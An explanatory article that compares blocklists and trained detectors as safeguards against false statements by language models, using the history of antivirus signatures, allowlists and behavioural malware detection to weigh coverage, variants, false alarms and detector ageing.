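# Blocklists and Learned Generalization as Safeguards Against False Statements by AI Models

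## What are the two kinds of safeguard?

Blocklists and learned generalization are two ways of keeping AI language models from stating falsehoods. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, write by predicting what text is likely to come next, and some of what they write is false. A blocklist is a collection of statements that people already know to be false, which the developer stops the model from repeating. Learned generalization is a trained system's ability to handle cases that were not among its training examples. A developer relies on it when training the model, or a separate detector, to cope with falsehoods that nobody has written down. People working in computer security faced a similar choice and started with signatures, which are patterns, such as a sequence of bytes, that identify a known malicious program.

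Both safeguards target model falsehoods, which are false statements that a language model presents as true. Lies told by a character in a story don't count, and neither do myths that the model repeats to correct them.

### Circulating and invented falsehoods

Some falsehoods are circulating falsehoods, which people were already spreading before the model repeated them. In July 2026 the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, asked chatbots whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in France illegally. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Meta AI replied that the claim came from a report in the magazine Le Point. Le Point never ran such a report, but pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until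 the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation. Many circulating falsehoods are older and more innocent. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested language models on 817 questions about common misconceptions, and OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack and that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis.

Other falsehoods originate with the model. These invented falsehoods are often called hallucinations. In 2023, for example, two New York lawyers opposing the dismissal of an injury claim against the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited at least six non-existent court decisions. ChatGPT had made them up, complete with quotations. When the court asked questions, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of such episodes, records a $5,000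 penalty. The database had reached 2,334 cases when Robert (2026) profiled Charlotin in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, which Charlotin attributes largely to better models and tools.

The two types have different causes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute the circulating type to "garbage in, garbage out": the training text contains errors, and the model reproduces them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that misinformation repeated often enough can dominate what the model learns. Invented falsehoods would appear even if every sentence in the training text were true. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has seen it once or never can't infer it, but the model has been trained to produce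 plausible text, and a wrong date is plausible. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Most tests of language models also encourage guessing, because "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess might score a point.

Researchers draw this line in different places. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) counts the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space as a hallucination, although people repeated it long before chatbots did. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates text that contradicts established knowledge from fabrication. Lin and colleagues come closest to the division used here. They call a false answer "imitative" if the model's training text made it likely. Their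 example of a different kind of error is GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123 (the correct answer is 152,643), which is not a falsehood that people spread.

An invented falsehood can also circulate. The judge in the Avianca case attached one of the fake decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis, the two major American legal databases, then imported its full text, with links to the other fake cases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They removed the text within days.

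### The parts of a blocklist

A blocklist consists of a catalogue, a matcher and an action. The catalogue is a maintained collection of known false claims, usually with corrections. NewsGuard sells one called False Claim Fingerprints, which Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes as a catalog of provably false claims. The matcher checks whether a piece of text makes a listed claim. The action is what the system does after a match, such as refusing to answer, deleting the sentence or attaching a correction.

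Ordinary commercial blocklists have the same parts, though their catalogues mostly hold words. Microsoft's content-safety service for developers lets a customer list up to 10,000 terms of at most 128 characters each. The service reports which term matched and where, and the customer chooses whether a match ends the analysis or Microsoft's trained classifiers also examine the text. Microsoft advises that the classifiers are enough for most purposes and that blocklists are for a customer's special needs. The 128-character limit is ample for a slur or a competitor's name but tight for a claim about Ukrainian soldiers, which a model can phrase in many ways.

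Each part can fail even when the others work. The catalogue may lack the claim, the matcher may miss it, or the action may be wrong, as when a system deletes a correction along with the myth it corrects. Coverage measures the catalogue alone. It is the share of a model's falsehoods that are already listed when the model produces them.

An allowlist, by contrast, lists what is acceptable, and the system refuses or flags everything else. The non-profit Free Law Project runs one for American court citations. Its tool compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it can't find, as Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. It can flag a fake case that nobody has discovered before, because the case is missing from the collection. The tool checks only whether a case exists, so a lawyer still has to read it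 to learn whether it supports the argument. Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme case, an imaginary system that answers only from a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and otherwise responds "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it would leave most questions unanswered.

### Learned generalization in the model and in a detector

One of the two forms of learned safeguard is a model trained to be truthful. Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text (pretraining) and then adjust it (post-training), for instance by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some falsehoods, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. In *Position Paper*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) propose "model immunization", a more direct version that trains the model on false claims paired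 with corrections. Both methods change the model's own behaviour, so there is no list to consult and no alarm to inspect afterwards.

The other form is a separate detector, which reads a statement and returns a verdict or a score. Lin and colleagues built an early one, GPT-judge, by training a small version of GPT-3 on about 22,400 answers labelled true or false. It agreed with human judges 90 to 96% of the time on answers from models left out of its training data. However, those answers were to the same 817 questions used in training, which made them much easier to judge than statements on an unfamiliar subject.

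Detectors differ in their input. *HAD* (2025) describes language models trained to spot eleven kinds of hallucination in finished text, including text that is unfaithful to a document the model was given. A probe is instead a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a sentence.

### Terms for errors

A false positive is a true or harmless statement that a safeguard blocks or flags. A false negative is a falsehood that the safeguard lets through. Precision is the share of flagged statements that are false. Recall is the share of false statements that the safeguard flags. The base rate is the share of checked statements that are false. When it drops, the same detector's precision usually drops too.

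A checker can have high precision but poor recall. *When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check whether reworded claims were still valid versions of the originals. Every rewording the model accepted was valid (100% precision), but it rejected more than four in ten of the valid ones (55.67% recall).

### From exact match to trained model

Several designs fall between a plain list and a trained model, and one product can contain nearly all of them. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the manual for a set of filters from Amazon's cloud business, covers exact word lists, hand-written patterns, forbidden topics, logical rules, trained classifiers and a check that answers stick to their source document.

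A made-up catalogue shows how the designs differ. Its only entry is, "According to a Harvard study, cracking your knuckles causes arthritis." Four other sentences might appear in a model's answers.

- Retyped: "according to a HARVARD study, cracking your knuckles causes arthr1tis"
- Paraphrased: "Harvard researchers have shown that people who pop their finger joints end up with arthritis."
- Name changed: "According to an Oxford study, cracking your knuckles causes arthritis."
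- New claim of the same type: "According to a Harvard study, coughing can stop a heart attack."

The retyped, paraphrased and renamed sentences are variants, which are changed versions of a listed item that keep its meaning or effect. Magomere and colleagues include swapping Harvard for Oxford among the edits people make to false claims as they spread. Although this swap may seem to change the meaning, the same fact-check applies to both sentences.

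| Safeguard | Retyped | Paraphrased | Name changed | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | No | No | No | No |
| Normalised string | Yes | No | No | No |
| Match by meaning | Usually | Usually | Usually | No |
| Hand-written rule | After normalising | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trained classifier | Probably | Probably | Probably | Perhaps |
| Trained model | Probably | Probably | Probably | Perhaps |

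An exact-string matcher compares characters, so it catches only the original entry. The developer could shorten the entry to "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis", which would also catch the Oxford sentence but would produce a false positive on "It is a myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis".

Normalising means removing superficial differences before comparing. The word filter from the software company Stream, for example, ignores capitals and allows for plurals and digits used in place of letters. Normalising can catch a retyped sentence, but it misses a paraphrase, which shares too few words with the blocklist entry.

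Matching by meaning, which fact-checkers call claim matching, means finding the existing fact-check that applies to a new statement. In the system that Magomere and colleagues tested, an embedding model turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A fast program retrieves the fact-checks whose numbers are closest to the statement's, and a slower model, the reranker, ranks them. Some fact-check always ranks first, even when none applies, so a blocklist built this way also needs a threshold that the top candidate must reach to count as a match. The top candidate for the coughing sentence should fall below it, because the catalogue has no entry on coughing.

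The matcher here is itself a trained system, so this kind of blocklist already depends on learned generalization, if only across different wordings of the same claim. Also, two sentences can be close in meaning when one is true and the other is false. Google's chatbot Bard once produced the false claim that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first image of a planet outside the solar system. The claim would be true if it named the Very Large Telescope in Chile instead, but a matcher may well score the two versions as almost identical.

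A hand-written rule describes a type of statement, so it doesn't need an entry for each particular claim. Suppose the rule flags every sentence that contains the word "study", a university's name and a medical condition. It catches the Oxford sentence and the one about coughing, but misses the paraphrase, which uses the word "researchers" instead. It also flags the true sentence "An Oxford study linked smoking to lung cancer", because it checks only the form of a sentence and contains no medical facts. So each step doesn't necessarily catch everything the previous one did. Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI* describes how customers can set each item as either an exact match or a written pattern, so its term "blocklist" covers two quite different safeguards.

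A trained classifier learns its conditions from labelled examples, whereas a programmer wrote the rule's conditions. The classifier might catch all four sentences, but it can miss even a sentence from its own training data, while an exact-match list always catches its own entries. When the model itself is trained to avoid false statements, there is no separate step that checks its output. This safeguard works when the false sentence never appears, so its successes are hard to count.

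### One catalogue, three uses

A catalogue of false claims can serve as a blocklist, as training data or as a test set. As a blocklist, it works if it contains the false claims that the model actually repeats and the matcher recognises them. As training data, it works if the model also learns to reject false claims that were left out of training. Raza and colleagues write that a model's rejection of the falsehoods it was trained on "proves little", because memorising is easy.

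A test set has to be representative, and the developers must not have prepared for it. NPR and NewsGuard turned 15 catalogued claims into 30 questions and found that six chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) had found earlier, in January, that eleven chatbots tested on ten false claims repeated them more than 28% of the time. Google objected to the NPR test because such questions are rare in normal use. That objection is fair if the result is used as an overall error rate, but weaker if the aim is to learn how chatbots handle propaganda. Neither test covers falsehoods that models invent, because these can't be catalogued before a model has invented them.

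These uses also interfere with each other. Lin and colleagues meant TruthfulQA only as a test, and a model trained on its questions can no longer be fairly tested with them. Similarly, NPR shared the questions that Microsoft's Bing had failed, and Bing now shows no AI summary for any of them. Whatever Microsoft changed, a better score on those questions could now come from a few patches that wouldn't prevent other false claims.

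## What did computer security learn from lists of known threats?

Antivirus programs are some of the oldest blocklists in computing. Brain, the first well-documented virus to spread outside a laboratory, turned up on several dozen diskettes at the University of Delaware in October 1987, and antivirus software soon followed. About a decade later, *Fighting Computer Viruses*, by Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues at IBM, reported more than 10,000 known viruses and about six new ones a day.

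### How a signature works

A signature starts with a sample, a copy of the virus that somebody has sent to the antivirus company. An analyst searches the sample for a sequence of bytes that ordinary programs don't contain. The sequence is typically 16 to 30 bytes long, out of the several thousand in the virus.

A sequence that short could also turn up in a harmless program, because programs share a lot of standard code. A signature taken from that code would flag thousands of harmless programs. If programs were random strings of bytes, such matches would be extremely rare. A byte has 256 possible values, so a given 16-byte sequence would appear at a given position about once in 256<sup>16</sup> tries, a number with 39 digits.

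Kephart and colleagues therefore automated the choice of signatures. They measured how often short byte sequences appear in a large collection of legitimate programs. For each new virus, their software then picked the sequence least likely to appear in a legitimate program. Their tests suggested that these signatures caused fewer false alarms than the ones human experts picked.

Next, the company sends the signature to its customers. IBM built a prototype that extracted and sent signatures without human help. A program on each PC sent suspicious files to a central computer, and a test machine ran them among decoy programs until the virus infected some. The system extracted a signature from the infected decoys, usually in less than five minutes, and sent it to the original PC and neighbouring PCs on the network.

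The scanner on the customer's computer does the matching, searching files and memory for all its signatures at once. The best scanners of the late 1990s could check 10,000 programs for 10,000 signatures in under ten minutes. After a match, the scanner can usually follow instructions for that virus on what to delete and how to rebuild the original program.

Some signatures are hashes instead, which are short numbers computed from a whole file. Changing any byte of the file almost always changes the hash, so a hash identifies only exact copies. A byte sequence can still match when the rest of the file changes. Even a list of signatures can generalise a little, because virus writers reuse each other's code. IBM found that one 20-byte "family signature" could recognise dozens of related viruses, including some that nobody had seen before.

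Lists suited the viruses of that time. IBM had been monitoring several hundred thousand PCs since 1990, and the ten most common viruses accounted for two-thirds of all incidents. Only about 5% of the known viruses ever appeared on those machines. A new virus usually took months or years to establish itself, which left plenty of time to write a signature.

The weakness of a signature is that it describes a program's form rather than the function that causes the damage. A programmer can rename or rearrange parts of a program, or add instructions that do nothing, without changing what the program does. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) pointed out that almost any harmless code can sit between the instructions of a virus, so a single virus has a huge number of possible variants. A scanner misses any variant that alters the sequence it looks for.

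### Cohen's proof that no detector is perfect

A better detector could look past these changes of form, but Cohen proved that none can be right about every program. He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. The proof is a short contradiction:

1. Suppose there is a detector, D, that examines any program and always reports correctly whether it is a virus.
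2. Write a program, C, that runs D on C's own code. If D reports "virus", C does nothing. If D reports "not a virus", C infects another program.
3. If D reports "virus", C never infects anything, so C isn't a virus and D is wrong.
4. If D reports "not a virus", C infects another program, so C is a virus and D is wrong.
5. D is wrong about C in both cases, so a detector that is always right can't exist.

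Cohen used similar arguments to show that no program can always tell whether two programs are versions of the same virus, and that detecting viruses by their behaviour can't be perfect either.

The proof does not rule out useful detectors, since one that failed only on contrived programs like C would be excellent. A detector that flagged every program would never miss a virus, but nobody could use it. Cohen suggested accepting some missed viruses and some false alarms in order to catch a large number of viruses. He also noted that a detector can be built for any particular virus, but that some virus can evade any particular detector. His example virus put the number 1234567 at the start of each file it infected, so a check for that number would stop it until somebody changed the number.

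The same argument applies to a perfect detector of falsehoods. Take the sentence "The detector will not label this sentence true." If the detector labels it true, the sentence is false, and if the detector doesn't, the sentence is true. But language models' ordinary mistakes, such as wrong birthdays and fake court cases, don't refer to the detector. Cohen's proof is therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who promises perfect detection, but not to expect a detector to do poorly on the errors that matter.

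### Testing scanners on variants

Around 2004, certification laboratories required a scanner to detect every virus on the WildList, a monthly list of viruses in circulation, and at least 90% of the known viruses that weren't in circulation. A scanner could pass by having a good catalogue of known viruses. The test didn't measure how well it detected altered versions of them.

*Testing Malware Detectors* (Christodorescu and Jha, 2004) tested whether commercial virus scanners could detect altered versions of known viruses. It used eight viruses written in Visual Basic, including the widespread Melissa and Anna Kournikova, and three scanners: Norton, Sophos and McAfee. All three had up-to-date signatures and detected all eight originals. The researchers then wrote a program that altered the viruses at random without changing what they did. It could rename variables, insert useless code, change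 the order in which the code was stored, or encode part of the virus so that it decoded itself when it ran. The program produced between 31 and 5,592 variants of each virus.

The scanners missed many of the variants. Reordering and encoding caused far more misses than renaming and useless code did, though McAfee caught almost all the renamed variants and Norton did well on reordered ones. The misses on reordered code are harder to excuse, because a scanner can recover the original order by following the program's jumps, while reading encoded text takes more advanced methods. With some signatures, changing one capital letter to lower case hid the virus, even though Visual Basic ignores case in its keywords. Normalising the text would have fixed that.

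The same scanner could do well on one virus and terribly on another. To find out why, Christodorescu and Jha hid different parts of each virus and noted when the scanner stopped detecting it. This showed which parts made up the signature. The table below gives their published results for four viruses. The first figure in each cell is the signature's length as a share of the virus, and the second is the share of variants the scanner missed.

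| Virus | Norton | Sophos | McAfee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Kournikova | 3%, missed 12% | 41%, missed 12% | 100%, missed 75% |
| Melissa | 100%, missed 87% | 100%, missed 100% | 23%, missed 5% |
| Lucky2 | 6%, missed 85% | 100%, missed 100% | 22%, missed 53% |
| Yovp | 7%, missed 56% | 100%, missed 100% | 20%, missed 38% |

When the signature was the whole virus, the scanner missed at least 75% of the variants. Shorter signatures did better on average, but their miss rates ranged from 5% to 85%. Norton's signature for Lucky2 was a single line of code, and it still missed most variants, presumably because the alterations often changed that line. Shorter signatures are also more likely to match harmless programs, but the experiment didn't test this because it included no harmless programs.

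The researchers accidentally caused one false positive when they saved a draft of their paper that contained the signatures they had found. The antivirus program on one researcher's computer flagged the document as infected and quarantined it.

Eight viruses in one programming language are a small sample, and the researchers warn against using the results to rank the three products. Because the alterations were random, they also don't show how often criminals altered their viruses or which changes they chose. The experiment does show that a scanner can recognise every original virus in a test and still miss most variants of some of them.

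### Ranum's case for listing the good

Marcus Ranum, a security engineer who had built early firewalls, argued in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005) that listing known threats, which he called "enumerating badness", was backwards. A typical antivirus package listed more than 75,000 viruses, and industry analysts counted between 200 and 700 new threats every month. Ranum had only about 30 programs installed on his own computer, so he proposed listing those and letting nothing else run.

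Ranum thought this allowlist would deal with spyware, viruses, remote-control Trojans, and attacks that run pre-installed software the owner never uses. It also wouldn't need an update whenever a new virus appeared.

Ranum had tried the idea on other problems. One client wanted to divert known attacks away from a banking website. Ranum persuaded the client to list the site's correctly formed web addresses instead, and to divert every request that didn't match one. He reported that the site had held up well. He had also written a program to search a firewall's logs for trouble. The first version looked for a list of bad signs. The second discarded every entry he knew to be uninteresting and showed him the rest, which turned up problems he would never have thought to look for. Omissions from this list were less disruptive than omissions from a list of permitted programs, because somebody only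 had to read an extra log entry instead of being stopped from working.

Security professionals who liked the principle doubted that people could apply it. Cruz (2005), in *Hacking*, a reply on a security mailing list, agreed that allowlists were much more effective but pointed out that the owners of most moderately complex systems don't know in detail what valid activity looks like, so they can't list it. Many administrators also look after software that other people wrote and chose. They barely have the power to get a patch installed, let alone redesign the security of the whole system. Ranum had anticipated part of this objection and asked how anyone could be a chief technology officer without knowing what the company's technology was doing. The question is fair, but it doesn't help an administrator who has to protect the system right away.

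Cruz also described a case where enumerating badness works well. Suppose developers have found a hole in an application and need two weeks to get a patch to thousands of systems. If nothing in normal traffic resembles the attack, a signature can block it within hours or days. The signature won't stop other attacks on the same hole, and it may tempt the company to delay the patch, but the systems are much safer in the meantime.

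Another critic on the list objected that allowlists don't scale, because a company with 1,000 users and 1,000 programs would need a table of a million permissions. Ranum (2005), in *Hacking's American as Apple Cider*, answered that no sensible company gives each user a separate set of 1,000 programs. Many companies give everyone the same standard set, so they need only one list. He conceded that many users hate being limited to a standard set.

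The comparison of 75,000 with 30 is flawed because it sets the world's known viruses against the programs on one man's computer. Kurt Wismer raised a similar point in a comment on the security expert Bruce Schneier's essay *Whitelisting vs. Blacklisting* (2011). Wismer wrote that, according to allowlist vendors, legitimate programs outnumber malicious ones by orders of magnitude and also appear more often. Ranum's arithmetic holds for someone who keeps a personal list and rarely installs anything, but a company that tried to list all the good software in the world would have a longer list to maintain than one that listed the malicious software.

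Schneier compared an office door, which works on an allowlist because only a few people have keys, with a casino, which uses a blocklist and lets in everybody except the people in its black book. Computers had mostly used blocklists because people use computers for so many different things. The exceptions were restricted machines, such as those in hotel lobbies, and closed platforms such as the iPhone, where Apple has to approve each program. Schneier expected allowlists to spread, but noted the drawback that whoever keeps the list decides what everyone else can run.

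Ranum's 30 programs stayed much the same from month to month, but a chatbot writes new sentences in almost every answer. An allowlist therefore suits only the parts of an answer that come from a fixed set, such as court citations.

### What happens when the list is late

A blocklist can fail because the right entry arrives too late. The browser Chrome used to check each web address against a list from Google's Safe Browsing, which warns people about dangerous websites. The list was stored on the user's device and updated every 30 to 60 minutes. But most unsafe sites now exist for less than ten minutes, according to Google's *Real-time, privacy-preserving URL protection* (2024). Li and Bawa (2024) make a slightly different claim in *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome*, a companion post from the same day, where they write that the average unsafe site exists for at most ten minutes.

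Either way, the old system was too slow. If Google had listed a site the moment it went up, and the site lasted ten minutes, a device that updated every 30 minutes would have had a one in three chance of receiving the entry while the site still existed. With updates every 60 minutes, the chance would have been one in six. The actual chances were lower because Google also needed time to find the site.

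In March 2024 Google moved the check to a list on its own server, which can include a site as soon as Google discovers it. The server also has room for a longer list than many phones and laptops can store. The difficulty was privacy, since a simple version would have told Google every address that a person visits. The new check works as follows:

1. Chrome looks for the address in a stored list of sites known to be safe. If it finds the address there, it uses the older check, which is faster.
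2. Otherwise, Chrome computes a 32-byte hash of the address and keeps only the first 4 bytes.
3. Chrome encrypts those bytes and sends them to a server that another company, Fastly, operates. This server removes details that could identify the user and passes the bytes on to Google.
4. Google's server sends back the full hash of every unsafe address that starts with the same 4 bytes.
5. Chrome compares these with the full hash it computed, and shows a warning if one is identical.

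This is still exact matching, with an allowlist checked first to save time. Li and Bawa expected it to block 25% more phishing attempts, which aim to trick people into giving away passwords and similar information. Their forecast gives an idea of how many attempts Google thought were getting through because of the delay.

Faster delivery removes only one part of the delay. Somebody still has to find the site and confirm that it is unsafe, and Google acknowledges that its real-time check protects people only from sites it has already confirmed. Google also offers an optional mode that adds machine learning, which can flag a site that is too new to be on the list or that hides its true behaviour from Google's systems. For most chatbots, a new blocklist entry can take effect immediately because they run on the developer's own servers, but someone still has to notice the falsehood and check it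 first.

### Why signatures survive

Signatures remain in use despite many predictions that they would disappear. ClamAV, an open-source scanner first released in 2002, still relies on them and received further fixes in November 2026 (ClamAV, 2026).

The ClamAV virus scanner's signature collection had grown "without bound" until the cost of distributing it became a problem (ClamAV, 2025). Its maintainers, a Cisco security group called Talos, decided to retire old signatures that had not matched anything in their own or their partners' data for a long time. In September 2025 the two main files were 163 and 62 megabytes. After the retirement in December they were 85 and 22, about half the previous total (ClamAV, 2025). The maintainers expected the scanner to need up to 25% less memory. They will restore a signature if its virus comes back, but some computers may be exposed to the virus before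 then.

Even the larger collection would fit easily on a phone, and searching files for fixed sequences takes little computing power. An analyst can add a signature in minutes without retraining a model and, if it causes trouble, delete it without affecting the others.

A match is also easy to explain. The scanner can display the virus's name and the bytes that matched, and an analyst can look up why they are on the list. Some of the signatures that Christodorescu and Jha uncovered were readable lines of code that copied the virus to another file or a floppy disk. A warning that a program is behaving suspiciously gives the user less information, and Kephart and colleagues noted that such warnings were more likely to be false alarms, because legitimate programs sometimes do the same things as viruses.

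These systems check so many items that they need low false alarm rates. Safe Browsing checks more than 10 billion web addresses and files a day and shows about 3 million warnings, or roughly 3 for every 10,000 checks, according to Li and Bawa. If a detector wrongly flagged one harmless item in a thousand, it would add about 10 million false warnings a day, far outnumbering the real ones. An exact match against a confirmed entry almost never causes a false warning unless the entry itself is wrong.

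## What did behavioural detection change, and what is its counterpart for falsehoods?

Behavioural detection identifies malware by what a program does when it runs. An altered virus can avoid matching a known signature, but it still has to copy itself into other files. A detector that checks for such actions may catch a version nobody has seen before.

### Learning what a program normally does

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, built a detector that learned how a program normally behaves and counted departures from that, much as the immune system reacts to whatever it doesn't recognise as part of the body. The detector therefore needed no description of any attack. It monitored system calls, the requests to the operating system (to open or read a file, for example) through which programs do their damage.

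The detector first records a normal run. For each call, it notes which calls come one, two and three places later. Suppose the normal run consists of eight calls:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

The detector doesn't need to know what the calls mean. It only builds this table:

| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
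| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | (none) |

Now suppose that in a later run the fourth call is "open" instead of "mmap". The detector compares every pair of nearby calls with the table and finds four that it doesn't contain:

1. "open" with another "open" three places later
2. "read" with "open" two places later
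3. "open" with another "open" immediately after it
4. "open" with "getrlimit" two places later

A run of eight calls has 18 such pairs, so the mismatch rate is 4 out of 18, or 22%.

The main experiment used sendmail, a program that delivers email. The researchers sent 112 test messages designed to use as many of its normal functions as possible, which produced over 1.5 million system calls. The resulting table had only about 1,500 entries, and hardly any new ones appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Other common programs had mismatch rates of roughly 5 to 32% against sendmail's table, while successful attacks on sendmail had rates between 0.3 and 4.2%.

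The table is an allowlist that the software learns from examples, so nobody has to write it. This partly answers the objection to Ranum's allowlists that administrators don't know what valid activity looks like. But if nobody uses a legitimate feature while the detector is recording, that feature will look suspicious later.

Unusual behaviour can also be harmless. Two email accounts that forwarded messages to each other in an endless loop produced a mismatch rate of 1.8%, higher than some of the attacks. An alarm sensitive enough to catch every attack would have gone off for the loop too. Forrest and colleagues didn't choose a threshold or measure false alarms on a mail server in ordinary use, and they called their results preliminary.

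They also expected to miss some attacks. In a race condition attack, the intruder grabs a file just before a program restricts access to it, and the program still makes its usual calls. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may not cause any unusual calls either.

### Good scores in papers, poor scores in use

Many researchers later reported good results with detectors that learned what was normal, but few organisations used them. In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World*, a paper on network intrusion detection. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding things unlike all of them. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector learns only from ordinary traffic and has to assume that everything else is hostile. That assumption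 would be safe only if the examples covered all ordinary traffic.

That assumption often fails because harmless network traffic is extremely varied. Each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, since an alarm shows only that something is unusual and the analyst must work out whether it is an attack. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little by comparison. Researchers also had few realistic datasets to test on, so a good score in a paper was weak evidence of how well a detector would work on a company's own network.

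More recent detectors learn from examples of both malware and harmless programs, but their test scores can still be misleading. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined three methods that caught about 95% of malware in a sandbox, an isolated computer for running suspicious programs. On records from real customers' computers, detectors trained in a sandbox caught about 17%. Training them on records from real computers raised this to about 49%. In each case, the detectors wrongly flagged 1% of harmless programs.

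Part of the gap arises because security products try blocklists and signatures first, so the behavioural detector gets only the programs that these couldn't classify. Adjusting the sandbox test for this reduced the detection rate from 95% to about 60%. The same program can also behave differently on different computers. Much malware stops if it detects that it is in a sandbox, so a detector trained there may learn that a very short run is a sign of malware, which doesn't hold on real computers. All the malware on the real computers had already got past one company's defences, so the 17% and 49% figures don't mean that antivirus products miss most malware.

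### How detectors age

Researchers can also overestimate a detector's performance if they mix old and new programs before splitting them into training and test sets. The detector then learns from malware that didn't exist when some of its test programs appeared. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect with 129,728 Android apps, about 10% of them malware. It used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. With the years mixed, two well-known detectors scored 0.91 and 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, they scored 0.58 and 0.32.

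These detectors examined an app's code without running it, so the result doesn't show whether detectors based on behaviour stay accurate for longer. Two later projects ran the same kind of test over a longer period. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and, like the earlier work, used features of the code. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, added records of what each app did in a sandbox. The table gives average F1 scores for LightGBM, a learning method that both projects tested.

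| Test | Near the training period | 2016–17 | 2018–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haque and colleagues, code | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Kamol and colleagues, code | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Kamol and colleagues, behaviour | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Behavioural detectors started with lower scores and declined just as much over time. The scores varied a lot from year to year, and F1 also depends on how much of the test set is malware, so small differences in the table mean little. The share of malware missed is more reliable. In the tests by Haque and colleagues, it rose from 1.7% to 51% and then 64%, while the false positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. A company that judged its detector by complaints about false alarms would therefore have thought it was improving.

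Retraining helps, but someone has to supply new labels. Kamol and colleagues tested a method that retrains monthly on up to 400 newly labelled apps. It scored 0.71 on code and 0.46 on behaviour in 2018–25. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) also found that retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

*Moirae* (2026) offers some evidence that detectors don't inevitably become less accurate on newer apps. It describes a group of AI agents that run an app and interpret its behaviour without training on labelled malware. Their accuracy stayed between about 87 and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while one conventional detector fell from 92% to 62%. The agents still missed about 23% of the malware from 2021, partly because some malicious behaviour never occurred while the app was running. The underlying AI models are presumably newer than the apps, so they may have learned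 about malware from those years, an advantage the older detectors didn't have.

### Behavioural rules need updates too

Some behavioural detection uses rules that engineers write. The security company CrowdStrike sends such rules to its customers' computers so that it can respond to new attacks without replacing its software. The Hacker News (2024) reported that one of these updates crashed millions of Windows devices on July 19, 2024.

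CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a counting error. A new category of rules, for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate, was supposed to check 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Nobody noticed at first because the early rules accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never needed to read it. A rule in the July update required a particular value, so the software tried to read the missing item, read memory it shouldn't have, and crashed Windows. A program that checked updates before their release had missed the problem because it had also been designed for 21 items.

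CrowdStrike describes these rules as separate from its machine-learning models, so the outage isn't evidence against learned detectors. But it does show that detecting behaviour instead of code still requires urgent updates, and that a bad update can still reach everyone at once. CrowdStrike now releases new rules to small groups of computers first and lets customers decide when to install them. A developer could do the same with a chatbot's blocklist. A careless entry probably wouldn't crash anything, but it could suddenly block correct answers for every user.

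### A sentence has no behaviour to watch

A false sentence can't be run like a program to see what it does. People may believe it and act on it, but they do the same with true sentences. Whether it is false depends on the world. "Sweden is not a member of NATO" was true on March 6, 2024, and false the next day. A detector that reads only the sentence and is never updated classifies it the same way on both days, so it must be wrong on one of them.

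Whether a program is malware also depends on context, though to a lesser degree. A program that encrypts all of a user's files could be ransomware or a security tool that the user installed. An analyst can at least learn what the program does by watching it run, but watching a language model write "Sweden is not a member of NATO" doesn't show whether the statement is true.

| Malware | Falsehoods | Where they differ |
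|---|---|---|
| Captured sample | Recorded false statement | Someone has to check the statement against the world |
| Signature | Blocklist entry | The entry has to match a meaning, which can take many forms |
| Variant | Rewording | One small word, such as "not", can make the statement true |
| Running the program | No direct equivalent | A sentence reads the same whether it is true or false |
| Attacker | Propagandist or hoaxer | Many model errors have nobody behind them |

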